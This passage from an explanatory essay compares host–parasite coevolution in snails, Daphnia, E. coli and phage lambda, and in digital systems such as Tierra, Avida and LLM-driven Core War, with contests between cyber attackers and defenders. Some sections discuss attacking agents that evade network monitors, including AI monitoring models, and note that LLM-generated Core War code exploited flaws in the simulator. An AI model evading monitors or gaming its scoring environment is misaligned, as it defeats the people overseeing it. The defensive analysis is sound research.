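- parasite B: 1 + 0.5(1 − h)

Start with 60 per cent type A among the hosts and 50 per cent among the parasites. Both host types have a fitness of 0.75, so their shares stay the same. Parasite A has a fitness of 1.3 and parasite B 1.2, so the new share of parasite A is

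(0.5 × 1.3) / (0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 0.52.

In the next generation, host A has a fitness of 0.74 and host B 0.76, and host A slips to 59.4 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

| Generation | Type A among hosts (%) | Type A among parasites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | 56 | 57 |
| 7 | 48 | 60 |
| 10 | 39 | 56 |
| 13 | 35 | 49 |
| 16 | 39 | 40 |
| 19 | 50 | 36 |
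| 22 | 64 | 39 |
| 26 | 71 | 53 |
| 32 | 48 | 70 |

Type A is rarest among the hosts in generation 13 and among the parasites in generation 19. It is most common among the hosts in generation 26 and among the parasites in generation 32. The parasites lag by six generations because parasite A keeps gaining as long as more than half of the hosts are type A, even after host A has started to decline. This lag is about a quarter of a cycle, longer than the lag in the pond could have been.

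Neither side makes lasting progress. The chance that a randomly chosen parasite matches a randomly chosen host stays between 47 and 54 per cent. Against the hosts of generation 26, however, parasites saved from generation 7 would succeed 54 per cent of the time, and those from generation 19 only 44 per cent. The older parasites do better because type A has become common among the hosts again.

The swings grow because the method changes both sides at the same moment and in whole steps. If both sides changed continuously, the swings in this example would stay the same size. *The Red Queen and the persistence of linkage-disequilibrium oscillations* (Kouyos, Salathé and Bonhoeffer, 2007) found that, in models that track combinations of genes, the swings shrank when time was continuous or the two sides took turns, although chance could keep them going. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*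 (Buckingham and Ashby, 2022), a survey of 219 theoretical papers, reports that changes in population size also tend to weaken cycles.

Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013) argue in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen* that changes in population size usually end cycling. They simulated two types of host and two matching types of parasite, with infections driving the numbers of both up and down. When numbers fell, a type that was already rare could disappear by chance, and even large populations soon lost a type. They conclude that a series of lasting replacements is more likely than continuous cycling.

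*Daphnia* does not fit this conclusion well. Some of its resistance variants are older than the species that carry them, according to *Long-term balancing selection for pathogen resistance maintains trans-species polymorphisms*, so they have survived very many epidemics. Dormant eggs may help preserve these variants, since a type that has vanished from the water can hatch from the mud years later.

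### Cycling without specialists

Cycling can also occur when no parasite specialises. *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* (Best, Ashby and colleagues, 2017) models hosts that differ only in overall resistance and parasites that differ only in overall infectivity, so the most infectious parasite is the most infectious against every host. More resistant hosts have fewer offspring, and more infectious parasites kill their hosts sooner and so have less time to spread.

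Resistance gives hosts a net advantage only while infection is common, and as resistance spreads, infection becomes rare. This feedback causes the cycle, and it can also make the breadth of bacterial resistance rise and fall. The model cycles only if resistance and infectivity both carry a penalty and the parasite always keeps some minimum ability to infect, however resistant the host.

Best and colleagues found that cycling was most likely when hosts and parasites met fairly often. When they rarely met, the penalty of resistance outweighed its benefit. When they met very often, both sides escalated, as SBW25 and its phage did in shaken bottles. One population could also split into two lasting types at lower encounter rates than those that produced cycling. The cycles were regular without specialists, but irregular and hard to predict under strict matching.

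Corporate security spending might go through a similar cycle. After a year of damaging attacks, companies spend more, attacks become less profitable and some attackers give up. After a few quiet years, the budget looks wasteful and companies cut it. This could happen even if every attacker used the same methods and only the effort on each side changed.

### When a popular defence becomes a weak one

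Matching would be more awkward for defenders. Suppose that 60 per cent of companies monitor their networks with one product and 40 per cent with another, and that an attacking agent can learn to evade only one of them. The more popular product is the better target, so operators copy the agents that evade it. Its customers then suffer more intrusions, although the product itself has not changed. If enough of them switch, operators will copy agents that evade the other product instead. A product's good record against last year's attacks is then a poor reason to choose it if most other companies have chosen it too.

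Old attacks would also become useful again. There is a precedent in viruses, some of which compete with defective copies of themselves that can multiply only at the intact virus's expense. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* describes an experiment in which a virus best resisted defective copies from its recent past but remained vulnerable to those from its distant past. Saved attack programs do not decay, so a type of attack that nobody has used for years is not extinct. This weakens Gokhale and colleagues' objection for software. A company that deletes an old detection rule because it hasn't raised an alarm for two years may make the attack it detected worth reviving.

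A success rate against current opponents would be a poor measure of progress. In the worked example it stays around 50 per cent while the populations change completely, and it would do the same if both sides were improving at equal speed. To find out whether they are improving, defenders need a time-shift test. They should also record how much damage each successful intrusion does, because in the pond the damage the parasite did rose while its infection rate against contemporary hosts did not.

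All of this requires that a method for evading one product work less well, or not at all, against the other. That may be true of an attack that exploits a quirk of one AI model used for monitoring, but not if the agent can carry both methods, check which product is running and pick the right one. Such an agent resembles the broad-range parasite in the gene-for-gene model. Cycling would then require that carrying both methods put attackers at a disadvantage, which is doubtful.

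Cycling also requires that defences be alternatives to one another. A machine usually runs one operating system at a time, so a company that moves its servers to a second one gives up the first. A company can add a new detection rule and keep the old ones, however, and the gene-for-gene model is the better guide to defences that accumulate in this way. The mix of defences also has to change in response to attacks, as defenders switch products or go out of business. If most customers stay with the popular product whatever happens, attackers will settle on it and no cycle will follow.

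A small experiment could show which model applies. A tester would run two agents, one trained to evade the first product and one trained to evade the second, against both products. If each agent does better than the other against the product it was trained on, the safer choice can alternate between the two products. If one agent does better against both, switching products will not help for long.

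## E. coli and its phages: new functions and new types

When host and parasite types rise and fall in turn, each side may only be returning to earlier forms. Coevolution can also produce abilities that neither side had at the start. The clearest evidence comes from *E. coli*, whose early contests with phages usually ended after about one round.

### A second way into the cell

The phage lambda infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. In 2012 Justin Meyer and colleagues reported that lambda could evolve to enter through a different protein, OmpF, which biologists had never seen it do in decades of study. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* (Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer, 2016) describes the experiment. The team started 96 cultures of *E. coli* B with a form of lambda that always kills the cells it infects, and moved one per cent of each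 culture into fresh medium every day for 20 days. Lambda gained the use of OmpF in 24 of the 96 populations, after 12 days on average.

The new ability required four mutations in one gene, *J*, which codes for the part of the phage's tail that attaches to the host. Phages with only three of the four could not use OmpF at all. Meyer estimated that the odds of all four arising at once were roughly one in a thousand trillion trillion, according to The New York Times (2012).

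The mutations did not arise at once, but gradual accumulation by chance would not have been enough either. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, put a culture at about N = 6.3 × 10⁹ phages and the experiment at about t = 960 generations, with a mutation rate of μ = 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ per DNA base. If selection ignored the four mutations, the expected number of phages to collect them all would be about

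N(μt)⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one success in every five million populations. The experimenters saw one in four. Selection must therefore have favoured the earlier mutations for some reason other than access to OmpF.

The reason seems to be that they made lambda better at attaching to LamB. Burmeister and colleagues took one phage from each of six populations, four days before phages there began using OmpF. All six attached to the original bacteria faster than their ancestor did. Meanwhile the bacteria had evolved resistance through mutations in *malT*, a gene that promotes the production of LamB. These mutants had far fewer LamB molecules on their surface, so lambda could infect them only with difficulty. By day 8 they made up nearly all the bacteria in every culture. Four of the six phages had a bigger advantage over their ancestor on these resistant bacteria than on the original ones. The other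 two did not, so six phages were too few to show that the bacteria's resistance had led lambda to use OmpF.

### Why an unchanging host would have been a poorer route

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on hundreds of phages by measuring lambda's fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every combination of mutations. Selection moves a population toward higher fitness, usually one mutation at a time, and the population gets stuck where any single mutation would lower its fitness. If the opponent evolves, the fitness values change, and a blocked path may open.

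They chose ten mutations in *J* that often appear as the phage evolves to use OmpF, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. They built 671 of these and let them compete for four hours, which gave fitness values for 580 combinations on the original bacteria and 131 on resistant ones. On the original bacteria, each further mutation tended to add less fitness than the one before. On resistant bacteria, fitness rose slowly at first, then steeply, and levelled off at a higher value.

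In computer simulations on these landscapes, lambda reached OmpF more often when the host switched from susceptible to resistant partway through than when it stayed the same. This was true for all nine switching times the researchers tried, though two of the differences could have been due to chance. The switch wasn't necessary in the simulations, since lambda sometimes reached OmpF against an unchanging host too. The results also rest on some guesswork, because the researchers had to estimate the missing combinations from neighbouring ones.

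Frozen samples from one of the original 96 populations give more direct evidence. The first mutation on the path to OmpF helped lambda only on the original bacteria, and the second helped only on resistant ones. Likewise, resistance gave the bacteria no clear advantage against the original phage, but its benefit grew as the phage improved. Each side's change therefore made the other's next change beneficial.

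Gupta and colleagues then reran the contest from different starting points:

| Phage at the start | Bacteria at the start | Populations that gained OmpF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 of 12 |
| Original | Already resistant | 0 of 12 |
| One or two mutations short of using OmpF | Already resistant | 16 of 24 |

Three successes against none is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would give a gap that large in this direction about one time in nine. It is more convincing given the earlier success rate of one in four, which would produce twelve failures in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.75¹²). The last row shows that resistance blocked the new ability only when it arose before lambda had most of the changes it needed.

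Some bacteria also changed an inner-membrane channel through which lambda's DNA enters the cell, and this drove some lambda populations extinct. In other populations, the bacteria and phage kept evolving defences and counter-defences at the inner membrane, as *Sustained coevolution of phage Lambda and Escherichia coli* describes. Koskella and Brockhurst note that *E. coli* B and lambda had a long arms race only after lambda gained its second receptor.

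### Nested and modular networks

In *Rapid bacteria-phage coevolution drives the emergence of multi-scale networks* (2023), Borin, Lee and colleagues show how new abilities can turn into new types. They grew another strain of *E. coli* with phage 21, a relative of lambda, in shaken flasks for 21 days. From one of the three cultures, they isolated 128 bacteria and 74 phages from different days and tested all 9,472 pairs.

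The results of such a test form an infection network, a record of which phages can infect which bacteria. In a nested network, the bacteria that a specialist can infect are a subset of those that a generalist can infect. In a modular network, phages and bacteria fall into separate groups, and infections happen only within a group. In this invented example, four phages face four bacteria, A to D:

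| Network | Phage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 1 | infects | – | – | – |
| Nested | 2 | infects | infects | – | – |
| Nested | 3 | infects | infects | infects | – |
| Nested | 4 | infects | infects | infects | infects |
| Modular | 1 | infects | infects | – | – |
| Modular | 2 | infects | infects | – | – |
| Modular | 3 | – | – | infects | infects |
| Modular | 4 | – | – | infects | infects |

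The two patterns can also combine. If phage 1 in the modular network could infect only A, and phage 3 only C, each of the two groups would be nested internally. Borin and colleagues found three groups that were each nested in this way.

The network was nested at first because the two sides escalated. Phage 21 also starts out using LamB. The bacteria lost LamB, and the phages evolved to use a protein called OmpC. The bacteria then lost OmpC, and the phages evolved to use OmpF while keeping the ability to use the other two. Losing one protein reduced the bacteria's growth rate by 14 per cent, losing two by 31 per cent and losing all three by 50 per cent. Each loss reduced the remaining growth rate by a larger share (14, then 20, then 28 per cent), which is the rising penalty that slows escalation in SBW25.

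A bacterium without any of the three proteins was completely resistant. One such mutant was found among 13 bacteria from day 12, but these mutants did not become common until the end, presumably because they grew slowly. Most bacteria kept OmpF and altered the loops that stick out from the cell. Phages then adapted to particular versions of OmpF, which created separate groups. A phage in one group was descended from a phage in another, and seven further mutations had let it infect new bacteria but stopped it from infecting the old ones. Within each group, further mutations broadened resistance and infectivity again, so the groups became nested too.

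Nested and modular networks are both common elsewhere. Dennehy cites an analysis of 37 studies that found mostly nested networks, while *Resolving the structure of phage–bacteria interactions in the context of natural diversity* reports a strongly modular one among 248 marine phages and 279 bacteria. Borin and colleagues showed that the combined pattern doesn't require physical separation, although biologists had often assumed it needed either that or a very long time. Separation does seem to help. In *Multistep diversification in spatiotemporal bacterial-phage coevolution*, Shaer Tamar and Kishony (2022) let *E. coli* swim across plates with a different phage and saw several types coexist, whereas well-mixed cultures often stagnate.

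But their network is weaker evidence that the types would have lasted. It pools bacteria and phages from different days, so the types in it may not have coexisted. By day 21, all but two of the 25 bacteria were completely resistant, and a phage population can't survive long without hosts it can infect. Results also varied across the 12 cultures. Phage 21 evolved to use a second protein in all of them but a third in only five, and the researchers mapped the full network in just one.

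### When one type takes over and when several last

Lambda has also split into two types in the lab. Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Ecological speciation of bacteriophage lambda in allopatry and sympatry*, started with a lambda that could use both LamB and OmpF. When they grew it on bacteria that had only one of these proteins, it became better at using that protein and worse at using the other. When they grew it on both kinds of bacteria together, it split into two lineages, each preferring a different protein.

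A split of this kind requires a trade-off. Suppose both kinds of bacteria are equally common, and a specialist always succeeds on one and never on the other, for an average success of ½. A generalist that achieves a fraction g of the specialist's success on each kind averages g, so it does better than the specialist only if g is above ½. *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of how pathogens evolve broad or narrow ranges, reports the same threshold from more detailed models. It adds that generalists do better when infections often pass between the two kinds of host. Separate niches favour specialists because their offspring then mostly meet the host that suits them.

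Penalties on broad resistance and broad infectivity can cause cycling, but they can also let many types coexist in a nested network, as Jover, Cortez and Weitz found in *Mechanisms of Multi-strain Coexistence in Host-Phage Systems with Nested Infection Networks* (2013).

For two specialists to coexist, each must also do better when it is rare. If 80 attackers compete for 50 targets of one kind and 20 compete for 50 targets of another, there are about 0.6 targets per attacker in the larger group and 2.5 in the smaller. The smaller group therefore grows until the two are equal in size. If attackers could share a target without loss, being rare would bring no such benefit, and a type with even a slight edge could take over.

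In *Competition-driven eco-evolutionary feedback reshapes bacteriophage lambda's fitness landscape and enables speciation*, Doud, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in lambda. They built all 512 combinations of nine mutations and tested them against different competitors. LamB specialists gained fitness when OmpF specialists were common, because fewer rivals were infecting the bacteria they used. In simulations where the fitness landscape shifted with the mix of phages, most runs ended with two types living together, but nearly every run ended with one type when the landscape stayed fixed.

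In these experiments, however, the bacteria could not coevolve, because the researchers supplied fresh ones every day. According to *Comparison of bacterial suppression by phage cocktails, dual-receptor generalists, and coevolutionarily trained phages*, lambda that coevolves with *E. coli* tends to become a generalist that uses both proteins. Selection favors generalists when the host keeps removing whatever the phage relies on, and specialists when two kinds of host stay available and unchanged. An attacker may therefore diversify more because its targets differ from one another than because they resist it.

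### New abilities and new types of cyber agent

The lambda experiments suggest that attacking agents facing changing defences will sometimes gain abilities that they would be less likely to gain against fixed ones. Partial defences may be the most likely to have this effect. Suppose a company cuts the number of machines that accept remote logins but leaves some open. Agents that are good at exploiting remote logins now have a larger advantage over other agents, and one of the new tricks they learn may also work against the backup system, which nobody had been attacking. The company could have removed the advantage of learning the trick by closing every remote login at the start, but doing so after agents have nearly learned it may be too late, as resistance was in the last row of the reruns.

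The prediction for new types is narrower. Attacking agents should split into several lasting types only if getting better at attacking one kind of network makes an agent worse at attacking another, both kinds of network remain common, and attackers compete for targets. Old industrial equipment that its owners cannot update might support its own specialists, since it changes as little as the bacteria that Meyer and colleagues supplied each day. One broadly capable type is more likely to take over when defenders respond quickly, especially if an agent loses little by carrying many methods.

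There are several reasons to expect less novelty from agents than from phages. Lambda's success depended on the bacteria evolving partial resistance at the right time. It also depended on the number of phages. A culture of 6.3 billion phages produces about 6 × 10¹² over 960 generations, more than ten million times the number of agents produced by replacing a thousand every day for a year. Even so, three-quarters of the populations never gained the new ability. Contests between many species may produce even less novelty. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* explains that each species is usually less dense in a mixed community, so any one pair meets less often and selects less strongly on each other. Most companies likewise face many kinds of attacker.

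But agents don't have to find new methods by random mutation. A phage cannot keep three useless mutations until a fourth makes them useful, whereas an agent can plan an attack whose first three steps achieve nothing until the last one works. The agent needs no sequence of opponents to lead it there, and its changes are far more likely to be useful than random mutations. The lambda result applies best where people or programs copy whatever worked last time without understanding why. Coevolution of that kind has also made digital organisms more complex, though programs evolved for the game Core War have tended to converge on similar behaviour.

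In Meyer's cultures, lambda's new ability stayed in the flask where it evolved, but an operator can copy a successful agent to every other network the same day. If each of ten separate contests has a one-in-four chance of producing a new method, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent. A defender can therefore infer little about what it will face next from seeing nothing new on its own network.

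## Programs that copy or fight inside a closed machine: Tierra, Avida and Core War

Researchers have also let computer programs evolve against one another inside simulated computers they cannot leave. These programs are closer to cyber agents than phages are, because they are code. In two of the systems, Tierra and Avida, the programs copy themselves. In the third, based on the game Core War, a language model rewrites the programs and the experimenters' software selects which ones to keep.

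### Parasites that nobody designed

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) released a single self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for about 60,000 instructions. Tierra gave every program a turn on the processor, deleted old and error-prone programs when the memory was 80 per cent full, and introduced random errors, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray, an ecologist, used a simulated computer partly for safety, because code that evolved on real machines might become a virus that changed too fast to eradicate.

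To copy itself, the program found the labels marking its beginning and end, calculated its length from their positions, reserved that much memory and called its copying routine, which also had a label. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turned the copying routine's label into the label for the end of the program. A program with this error copied only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but when they called for a copying routine, Tierra searched the nearby memory, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. If a full-length program lay within that distance, its code copied the short one.

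Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites:

| Length in instructions | How the program reproduces |
|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | Copies itself |
| 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Copies itself, and in some versions resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Uses a neighbour's copying routine, and in one version gets round the resistance |
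| 80, with 19 instructions changed | Copies itself, and takes over the processor time of parasites that call its routine |
| 61 | Copies itself, but only when next to similar programs |
| 27 | Sits between those programs and captures their processor time |

Ray tested some of these relationships directly. A 45-instruction parasite placed between two resistant hosts multiplied a little and then died out, though it persisted alongside the ancestor. Ray also tried fifteen 51-instruction parasites against the same resistant host, and only one could persist. The altered 80-instruction program drove the parasites extinct. Ray describes examples without counting outcomes across runs, so the table is evidence of what can evolve but not of how often it does.

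Ray let any program in Tierra read and run another's code, but not overwrite it. In the communities that Ray studied most closely, the division of processor time favoured short programs. Ray kept Tierra's language to 32 instructions so that random changes would often leave a working program. The ancestor could only copy itself, and no rule called for parasites or resistance. Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, "I had no idea" that such types would appear. Although Ray did not intend the parasites, they relied on the permission to read and run other programs' code and on the advantage for short programs, both of which Ray had built in. Anyone who runs many agents on shared machines should therefore check what the agents can do with one another's tools and files, as well as what their instructions tell them to do.

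Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, also tested whether parasites preserve variety. With random errors switched off, a population that started with hosts of 20 different lengths had only eight of those lengths left after 30 million instructions. In a repeat run with one type of parasite added, 16 were left, counting the parasite. When one type of host and one type of parasite lived together, their numbers rose and fell, because parasites died off whenever hosts became scarce. This differs from the cycling of snails and flatworms, because neither side had a second type that could replace the first.

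### Avida: complexity as a way out

Avida, a later system, has parasites built into its rules. Hosts and parasites are separate kinds of program, and neither can evolve into the other, as *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains. Avida therefore can't show parasitism arising unplanned, but researchers can use it to repeat a contest many times and change one condition.

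Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, asked whether parasites make hosts more complex. A host earned the resources to reproduce by performing any of nine logic functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity by the fewest NAND operations needed to perform it. NAND is a basic logic operation from which all the others can be built. The simplest functions need one NAND operation, and the most complex, EQU, needs five. Hosts gained nothing extra for performing a more complex function. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

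All populations started with a host that could perform only one of the simplest functions. After 500,000 time units, EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations that coevolved with parasites and in none of the 50 that evolved alone. Complexity rose a little even without parasites, because hosts could not become simpler than their ancestor and some became more complex through random drift.

Zaman and colleagues propose that the difference arose because the parasites had a kind of memory. Individual parasites often came to perform four or five functions, including some that hosts had already abandoned. These parasites could still infect a host that went back to an old function, so hosts escaped by evolving new functions, which were complex once the simple ones had run out. Without this memory, hosts might have switched back and forth between a few simple functions. Escalation doesn't explain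 the difference, because a complex function doesn't make a host safer from parasites in general. Any parasite that performs the same function can infect it.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the parasites that the hosts faced:

| Parasites | Complexity that the hosts reached |
|---|---|
| None | Lowest |
| Coevolving throughout | Highest |
| Coevolving, then removed halfway | In between |
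| A fixed mixture saved halfway through an earlier run | In between |
| A replay of the changes in an earlier run | In between |
| One mutant at a time | No different from having no parasites |

In the last of these treatments, the researchers picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Each side kept adapting to the other, but no parasites with older abilities survived alongside the new ones, and the added complexity disappeared. This is good evidence for the memory explanation.

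The fixed mixture and the replay suggest that parasites also have to respond to the hosts they currently face. The replay is weaker evidence because parasites died out in 30 of its populations, compared with 12 of the coevolving ones, so many hosts spent part of the run without parasites. Only three of the 49 fixed mixtures died out, yet hosts facing fixed mixtures fell well short of those facing coevolving parasites.

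Avida also produced lasting types. In populations with coevolving parasites, the most recent common ancestor of the hosts alive at the end typically lived in the first 3 per cent of the run, so several host lineages had survived side by side for nearly the whole run, as the diversification pattern requires. Without parasites, that ancestor typically lived about 70 per cent of the way through.

The rules contributed a lot to this result. Each extra function exposed a host to more parasites, so most hosts performed only one, but a parasite gained potential hosts with every function it added. If a wider range of functions likewise burdens network defenders but not attackers, attackers who never discard an old method could push defenders into ever more complicated defenses. Those defenses need not be any stronger, just as a host that performs EQU is safe only until a parasite can perform it too.

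### How Digital Red Queen works

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, in a simple language named Redcode. The warriors share a block of memory and take turns executing one instruction each, and the last one still running wins. A warrior can crash another by writing a fatal instruction where the other is about to execute. Some warriors scatter these instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for opponents before attacking.

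Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Later researchers did evolve warriors through random changes, though mostly in much smaller memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, make the changes, with a Redcode manual in its prompt. The model writes the warriors but plays no part in the battles.

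The process goes as follows:

1. It starts from one warrior, w₀, which in the main experiment was the work of a human player.
2. The software picks a warrior at random from those it has stored and asks the language model for an improved version.
3. The new warrior fights the champions of all earlier rounds at once, in 20 battles with random starting positions, and receives an average score.
4. The software sorts warriors into the cells of a grid according to how many parallel threads they launch and how much of the memory they use. Each cell holds one warrior, and a newcomer replaces it only by scoring higher. This method, called MAP-Elites, keeps unusual warriors available as starting points even when they are weak.
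5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the highest-scoring warrior becomes the champion of the round. The software adds it to the list of opponents, and the next round begins.

As a formula, the search in round t is for

w_t = arg max_w E[F(w; {w₀, …, w_{t−1}})],

which means the warrior w with the highest expected score F against all the earlier champions. The expectation E is an average over random starting positions. Kumar and colleagues call F fitness, but it is a score for surviving and for outlasting others, and the number of successors depends on it only because the software makes it so. If N warriors fight for T steps, warrior i scores

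F = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ/(A₁ + … + A_N),

where the sum runs over the steps and A is 1 for a warrior that is still running and 0 for one that has crashed. At each step, in other words, the survivors share N/T points equally. If two warriors both last to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5.

### From specialists to generalists

A single round of evolution produces specialists. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7 per cent of human-written warriors on average, and the best set of eight attempts together beat 22.1 per cent. Kumar and colleagues then ran one round of 1,000 repetitions against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1 per cent of the 294 and beat or tied 96.3 per cent.

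A single specialist beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors on average. The higher figure mostly measures success against opponents used in the search, since each human warrior had a specialist evolved to beat it. An attacker with such a collection would have to know which defence it was facing and pick the right program. If it can't, the lower figure is a better guide to how well it would do.

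Kumar and colleagues next ran the process for many rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. They tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. The share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds. One of the strongest champions beat 80.1 per cent and tied another 4.4 per cent.

Champions from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, measured by each warrior's scores against the 317 opponents, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compared the code using text embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and found about as much variation between runs in late rounds as in early ones. Embeddings might miss similarities that matter in Redcode, but they do capture something relevant, because a simple statistical model could use them to predict 46 per cent of the variation in how many opponents a warrior beat or tied.

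The convergence in behaviour was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by pooling many runs. At the rate they estimated, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

They also varied how many past champions a new warrior had to face. With ten instead of one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, fell by 77 per cent. The drop mainly confirms that the search worked, because every such cycle includes at least one later champion that loses to an earlier one, and scoring warriors against all past champions selects against such losses. It is weak evidence about whether types in a living population would become common and rare in turn, because it concerns only which champion beats which.

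Training against past opponents seems to help programs beat new ones. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite strategies for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats. Their system added each new champion to the pool of opponents. The resulting strategies won 61.7 per cent of games against opponents they had never faced, compared with 34.2 per cent for the best rival system, which used a fixed pool. Against familiar opponents, the rival did slightly better, winning 78 per cent to about 74. Past champions may account for only part of the gain, because Li and colleagues also made other changes, such as giving more weight to the hardest opponent and testing promising strategies in more games. The comparison rests on three runs of each system.

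Defenders could apply the same idea by testing each new defence against every attack they have saved, not just the latest.

### One lineage and frozen opponents

After the Core War results came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *Import AI 440* (2026) that the world will "look a lot like Core Wars", with millions of AI agents competing in fields from cybersecurity to economics. The experiment supports this prediction less strongly than its name, Digital Red Queen, suggests, because it does not contain two coevolving populations.

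Every warrior both attacks and defends, so there is only one kind of competitor. New warriors adapt to past champions, which never change and so cannot adapt back. Under Dennehy's definition, this is evolution rather than coevolution. Each round adds only one champion to the list of opponents. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces a single line of descent and does not update earlier strategies. *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that did the work with researchers at MIT, leaves simultaneous coevolution to future research.

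Past champions stay in the opposition unchanged, so each new one makes up a smaller share of it, from half for the second to only a tenth for the tenth. The task therefore changes less and less, and this alone would be expected to make warriors within a run settle down. A time-shift test could not show whether they had escalated, because the search selected later champions to beat earlier ones, and they should do so even without escalation. The 317 human warriors are a better yardstick because they are independent of the line of descent.

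In Avida, hosts became most complex when their parasites could respond to them. Core War champions that could respond to new warriors might likewise push them further than frozen champions do. The analogy is loose, because the Avida experiments measured the complexity of functions, while Kumar and colleagues measured success against a range of opponents.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) comes closer to coevolution. A language model revised the written rules of two factions of agents, Red and Blue, over the same 30 generations. When each faction's score depended only on its own results, Red evolved to gather resources for its own projects and did not attack Blue. The researchers then scored each faction by its lead over the other. The scores swung widely at first, then oscillated around equality. Equal scores, like any success rate against current opponents, don't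 show whether either side was improving. The first result is a warning that evolving two populations side by side does not make them antagonists unless one side's gain is the other's loss.

Tierra and Digital Red Queen also differ in how much control the experimenters have over selection. Tierra is an ecosystem in which parasites became common because they left more copies, not because anyone chose them. Ray argued that selection by a designer's fixed criteria can never be as inventive as this. He also quotes a warning by Cariani, a researcher on emergence in robotics, that devices which set their own criteria would be of little use to people because those criteria might diverge from ours. Digital Red Queen is a breeder scenario because the copies that Core War warriors can make of themselves during a battle vanish when it ends, and only the score determines what happens next.

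Some of the code generated during breeding exploited flaws in the Core War simulator, for example by making numbers grow astronomically large, so Kumar and colleagues had to modify the simulator. They could fix this because they controlled the machine and could see what the programs were doing. An operator who releases attacking agents onto other people's networks has much less control and sees much less of what the agents do.

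### Does convergence count against diversification?

The Core War runs could not have shown a lasting split among champions, because each run selected a single champion per round. The convergence in Core War therefore does not contradict the prediction that attackers will split into several lasting types. The variety within a round does not support the prediction either, because the grid protects a warrior in one cell from better warriors in the others.

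The convergence in Core War does count against the prediction that separate contests will diverge, as biologists see when the same two species coevolve in different places. Replicate cultures of SBW25 came to differ in the phages they resisted. In Tierra, runs that began with the same ancestor got stuck at different minimum lengths of 22, 27 or 30 instructions. The Core War runs, however, began with different warriors and grew more alike in behaviour. If attacking agents evolved in the same way, those from unconnected criminal groups might end up doing similar things.

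One reason for caution is how the researchers measured behaviour. Two warriors that each beat 90 per cent of the human warriors must get the same result against at least 80 per cent of them, however differently they fight, but two that each beat 30 per cent could get the same result against as few as 40 per cent. Some of the convergence could therefore be a by-product of the warriors winning more often.

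The other is that the same language model made every change in all 96 runs. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, extended Digital Red Queen to teams of four language models that passed their champions to one another, keeping the total number of requests to the models about the same. Four different models filled 80.6 per cent of the cells in the grid. Four copies of one model filled 59.0 per cent, no better than the 63.0 per cent that a single model reached alone. The result suggests that a single model limits the variety available to evolution, although a cell can hold a weak warrior, so filling more cells does not necessarily mean producing more lasting types. Repeating the 96 runs with a different model in each group of runs would show how much of the convergence comes from Core War and how much from GPT-4.1 mini.

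Core War also lacked the conditions for a population to split into specialists. In phage lambda, two specialists could coexist because each was worse at infecting the other's host and did better when rare. A Core War warrior is scored against all past champions together and gets no bonus for being unusual, so the search should favour generalists unless combining strategies makes a warrior much worse at each. Some warriors did combine several strategies, including one that both copied itself and scattered fatal instructions.

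Avida met more of the conditions, since breadth carried a penalty for hosts and a type that few parasites could infect had an advantage. Several host lineages lasted. Together, the two systems suggest that whether one generalist or several types last depends heavily on how successors are chosen. An operator who repeatedly copies the one agent with the best average record will probably get a generalist. Several types are more likely to last if many operators work on different targets, or if agents spread by their own success and do better when they are rare.

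If agents do converge in behaviour, the Core War runs suggest that their code may still differ. A defender with a sample of one attacker's code might then fail to recognise another that behaves almost the same way. Detection based on what a program does, such as launching many threads or copying itself, would be more likely to catch both.

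## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

In Core War, new warriors adapted to past champions that could not adapt back. Researchers have also trained systems in which both sides keep changing. Hillis (1990) describes one of the first, which was unrelated to security, in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. He evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order, aiming to sort any list of sixteen numbers with as few comparisons as possible.

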